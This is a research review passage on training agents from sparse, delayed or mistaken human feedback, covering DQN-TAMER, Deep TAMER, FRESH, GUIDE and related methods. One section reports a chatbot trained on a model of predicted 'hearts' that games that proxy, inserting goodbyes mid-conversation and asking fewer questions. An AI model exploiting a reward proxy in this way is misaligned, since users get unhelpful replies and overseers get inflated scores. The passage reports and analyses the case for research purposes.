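This program uses action biasing with neural networks. Both weights start at 1, and the program multiplies the teacher's weight, α_h, by 0.9999 at every step. The teacher's influence therefore halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to 1% in about 46,000.

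The first task was an 8 × 8 maze in which the agent started at a distance of 5 from the goal. Each step gave a reward of −0.01, and reaching the goal gave 1. In the second task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination, so the right direction changed after the pickup. A program acted as the observer. It gave +1 for a step that brought the agent closer to its target, measured in rows and columns, and −1 for any other step. Because this distance ignores walls, the program would also penalise a necessary detour.

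Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with three other learners: deep Q-learning without feedback, deep Q-learning with feedback added to the reward, and Deep TAMER, which ignores the task reward. They averaged 30 runs of each, leaving out extreme results.

In the maze, reward shaping beat the learner without feedback only when remarks were immediate. When remarks could arrive up to two steps late, it did no better than that learner. However, the shaping learner treated every remark as immediate, while DQN-TAMER spread each one over three recent steps. A fairer test would have spread the remarks for both, so this result doesn't rule out that reward shaping can handle late remarks.

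Every method that used remarks performed worse when remarks were rarer. Deep TAMER's performance fell most, since it has no other source of information, and DQN-TAMER's fell least.

In another test, the observer left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving in both tasks, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task reward and did better than the other methods. The observer's influence fades gradually, because H still predicts what the observer would have said and its weight shrinks slowly. But the weight shrinks at the same rate whether the observer is still there or has left.

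### Which step was the remark about?

The usual remedy for late remarks is to spread each one over several recent steps. Knox and Stone built this into TAMER. The program assumes a probability distribution for the delay, an idea that *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks. If a step lasted from time t_s to t_e and the remark came at time t_f, the step's weight is

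w = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t_f − t_e to t_f − t_s

where f(t) is the probability density of a delay of t seconds. In other words, w is the probability that the remark was about that step.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, use these weights to train the feedback model. For a remark h, the program minimises

w [H(s, a) − h]²

for each recent step. The original TAMER instead requires the weighted predictions for all the steps together to add up to h.

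Suppose the corridor agent moves right in cell 1, left in cell 2 and right in cell 1 again. The person says "good" about the first move and "wrong" about the second, each one step late. The table shows the value of H that best fits these two remarks under three assumptions about the delay:

| Move | Remarks are immediate | Delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps equally likely | Probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 |
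|---|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 1 | −1 | −0.33 | +0.20 |
| Left in cell 2 | +1 | 0 | −0.33 |

A learner that assumes the remarks are immediate gives both moves the wrong sign. The last column uses the true delays of Arakawa and colleagues' observer and gets both signs right. With equal weights, two remarks are too few to tell the moves apart, and the agent would need remarks about them in other sequences. DQN-TAMER used equal weights in the experiments and still learned well, so a rough guess about the delay can be enough if the agent has varied experience.

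A badly wrong guess about the delay does more harm. In Deep TAMER's bowling game, which ran at about 20 steps per second, the program treated all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely, so each remark affected about 76 steps. Warnell and colleagues also tried the distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which puts about 87% of its weight on the last second, and agents did worse with it. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The suggested distribution gives less than 1% of its weight to actions more than 2 seconds old, while the flat one gives them 53%. The comparison was small, with nine trainers for one distribution and eight for the other, but it shows that the delay depends on what people wait to see as well as on how fast they react.

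GUIDE shifts every signal by the same number of seconds, a delay Zhang and colleagues chose after trying the tasks themselves. People with faster reflexes trained better agents in the hide-and-seek game. The researchers suggest that these people's feedback lined up better with the right moment, so using one delay for everyone probably puts slower people at a disadvantage.

### When the feedback is wrong

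Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car in a real maze, using a camera pointed at a person's face. The program counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It gave about 15% of the expressions the wrong sign, but the car still learned to find its way.

If such errors are random, they weaken the feedback but don't reverse it on average, as with the errors of the voice robot's recogniser. A person who frowns when concentrating would be a more serious problem, because the program would treat close attention as criticism of the car. The car was only a demonstration that didn't include a comparison with error-free feedback, so we can't tell how much the errors slowed the car's learning.

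Lin and colleagues tried to build an agent that could decide when to follow its teacher. The agent had to find an object in a three-dimensional maze modelled on Minecraft, seeing only images from its own position. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for picking up the object. The teacher was a program that labelled each available action good or bad before the agent moved, and the system then picked one of the good actions at random. This advice about the next action carries more information than a comment on the last one.

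A component called the arbiter chose between a random action, the Q-network's action and the advised action, using three checks:

- The exploration check decides whether to act at random. Its probability is 1 for the first 600 episodes and then falls to 0.01 by episode 2,000.
- The confidence check compares the Q-network's current prediction error l with the largest error so far, l_max. The agent turns to the teacher with probability 1 / (1 − ½ ln(l / l_max)). This is 1 when the error is at its maximum and about 0.3 when the error has fallen to 1% of it.
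- The consensus check tracks how often the advice matches the Q-network's own choice. Each match raises the probability of listening slightly and each mismatch lowers it. It takes about 230 mismatches in a row to bring that probability from 1 to 0.5.

With accurate advice, the agent learned the harder of two mazes faster and much more reliably than the same learner without a teacher. In the easier maze, advice made no difference. Most of the gain came from the confidence check, while the consensus check slightly reduced performance when the advice was perfect.

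When only 50% of the teacher's answers were correct, which is no better than chance, the agent performed as well as the learner without a teacher. Lin and colleagues argue that this indicates how the system would handle silence, because missing feedback can count as wrong feedback, but they didn't test silence. An agent that gets no advice could use its own network, which should be easier than resisting bad advice. But a teacher might fall silent in the most confusing parts of the maze, where the agent most needs help, and random errors don't reproduce that pattern.

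The arbiter would also waste much of a real person's effort. It uses neither the teacher nor the Q-network in the first 600 episodes, although people tend to comment most at the beginning. Its measure of confidence is also unreliable. If the agent has never found the object, the network can accurately predict a penalty of 1 for every step, so its error could be low even though it hasn't learned where the agent should go.

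### Letting a model fill the gaps

The main remedy for rare remarks is to have the feedback model predict feedback for the steps that received none. Deep TAMER stores each remark with the steps it might refer to and retrains its feedback model, H, on the stored remarks every 10 steps, while its trainers made about one new remark every 25 steps. Reusing old remarks doesn't add information, but it lets the network train more often than new remarks arrive.

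A network will produce a prediction for any state, even one unlike any the person has judged, so *FRESH* uses a prediction only where the model seems confident. It also avoids late remarks by having the person judge recordings of earlier play, which the program can slow down. The person marks actions and states as good or bad, and can say "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording.

The feedback model has ten output sections for actions and ten for states. Each learns from a different random subset of the remarks, so the sections tend to disagree where there is little evidence. The program measures confidence as

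c = 1 − standard deviation of the sections' predictions

An action earns a bonus r_a of 1 if it is the one the model considers best and c is above 1 − β_a. Otherwise r_a is 0. The bonus r_s for reaching a good state follows the same rule with its own threshold, β_s. The agent then learns from

r = task reward + 0.2 r_a + 0.1 r_s

*FRESH* reports tests on two Atari games, starting with 500 remarks about random play for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing. The program asked for more remarks every 30 episodes. In Bowling, the agent averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert. Double DQN, an improved form of deep Q-learning, averaged 70.5 after much longer training. In Skiing, the agent scored about −4,400, the same as a human expert. Deep TAMER had already reached about 180 in Bowling without the task reward, so most of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning there came from human feedback,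 and only a little came from combining it with the task reward.

The confidence measure helped. With a single output section and no measure of disagreement, the average Bowling score fell below the expert's. But the best thresholds rejected only about 3% of action predictions and 15% of state predictions. A stricter action threshold, which rejected about 15%, gave worse results.

A weakness of the formula for action confidence is that its result depends on the order in which the programmer listed the actions. The formula calculates the standard deviation from the numbers that identify the actions. If five sections choose action 1 and five choose action 2, the standard deviation is about 0.53, and the program accepts the prediction. If they split evenly between actions 1 and 4, it is about 1.58, and the program rejects the prediction, even though the sections disagree just as much.

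Early in training, when the remarks covered too few situations, the agent could still get stuck repeating actions that earned bonuses. The designers added a penalty that cancels the bonus when the screen hardly changes between steps. They suggest converting the predictions into potentials as a more general solution.

### How a filled gap spreads an error

A mistaken remark directly affects only the steps it refers to, but once a feedback model has learned from it, the mistake affects every situation that looks similar. The learner makes this worse because it seeks out situations where the predictions are highest, including those where they are too high.

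Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to write goodbyes. Hearts were so rare that Han and colleagues trained the chatbot on a model's predictions of them. In that model's training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model learned this association, which was accurate for those messages, but it also rewarded goodbyes in the middle of conversations.

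The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1 in training, and to 2.8% at a weight of 0.3. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version trained with the 0.3 weight kept saying goodbye.

These goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% rise in real hearts. Even if they still earned twice the average, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total by about 2%. Han and colleagues think most of the rise came from a more cheerful tone. The error was therefore easy to miss in the overall figure, which made the model's predictions seem to work well. To prevent it, the researchers suggest counting a predicted heart only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a heart can't make up for an unhelpful goodbye.

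Another way to limit errors is to compare each prediction with the learner's own experience. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, using corrections instead of judgements. The person indicates which direction to change an action, for example more or less force. One network learns to predict the corrected action in new states, and a second learns Q-values from the task reward. The agent then chooses between its own action and the predicted correction, taking the one with the higher Q-value.

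The Q-values are unreliable at first, so the program doesn't use this check for the first 4,000 steps. After that, a bad correction loses its influence as soon as the agent's own action has a higher Q-value. In simulations, wrong corrections hardly slowed this learner down, while a method that learned from corrections alone failed when more than 10% of them were wrong. When three people trained both systems, their inconsistent feedback made the corrections-only method fail. Scholten and colleagues didn't model delays, so their results don't show whether the method can handle late corrections.

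### Learning after the person has gone

In the same study, an agent controlling a simulated spacecraft had a teacher that could fly it but not land it. The agent learned to land using the task reward, and so outperformed its teacher. As with DQN-TAMER, a second source of information made the teacher's limits less important.

The more an agent relies on predicted feedback, the more the quality of the feedback model matters. Ji and Chen studied this with recordings from the 50 people who had trained GUIDE's agents. After the people left, the agents trained with a feedback model for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the two maze games.

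Ji and Chen's version of GUIDE's model predicts which of two nearby moments the person preferred, rather than predicting scores. It treats differences of less than 5% of the score range as ties. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, it beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure maze, so comparing nearby moments doesn't make up for careless feedback.

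Ji and Chen then let the 50 people's models vote on which of two clips was better, and trained a new model on the share of votes. Agents trained this way did best in all three games. In the two mazes, they even beat agents trained on rewards that experts had designed around exploration and distance to the target. Pooling everyone's scores to train a single model worked worse in the mazes, because people had given conflicting scores to similar clips.

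Voting can't remove errors that most people share, and it needs more than eight hours of feedback for each maze game. Collecting that much feedback may be practical for a company with many users, but not for someone who wants to teach a robot at home and then leave it to practise.

### Few judgements from real people

Most of the evidence about rare, late and wrong remarks comes from simulated teachers, whose errors follow simple rules. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recordings of an agent's behaviour. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to recordings with similar task rewards. Some of these differences may reflect preferences that the task reward leaves out, so they aren't necessarily mistakes.

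An agent can get feedback at every step by reading a person's brain activity while they watch. This feedback is more frequent than spoken remarks, but noisier and less deliberate. Poole and Lee describe a brain signal that appears within half a second of a person seeing an error, much sooner than a spoken remark. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) tested brain-signal feedback with 12 people. Robots trained with this feedback learned better than robots trained on a sparse task reward, even when the program read the person's signals less accurately.

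How much weight the person's feedback should get also depends on whether they keep commenting. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results with 0.7. It suggests starting with a low weight, to encourage exploration, and raising it later. DQN-TAMER instead lowers the weight over time. Raising the weight might suit a reliable teacher who stays, but if the teacher leaves, the agent would depend more and more on old predictions.

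Other recent methods ask people for more informative judgements. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, such as "more to the left", to train a model that guides a robot's exploration. In simulations, the robot needed significantly fewer of these labels than ordinary scores.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested learning from a small number of comparisons that stopped before training ended. Five volunteers watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot opening a window and chose the better one. They answered 20 questions after every 10,000 training steps, for a total of 400, and none after step 200,000. A standard method that learned its reward from the comparisons alone struggled. The new method used the comparisons to improve a rough reward written by a programmer, and it learned faster and succeeded more often. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so their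 judgements were probably more consistent than if they had only watched the robot.
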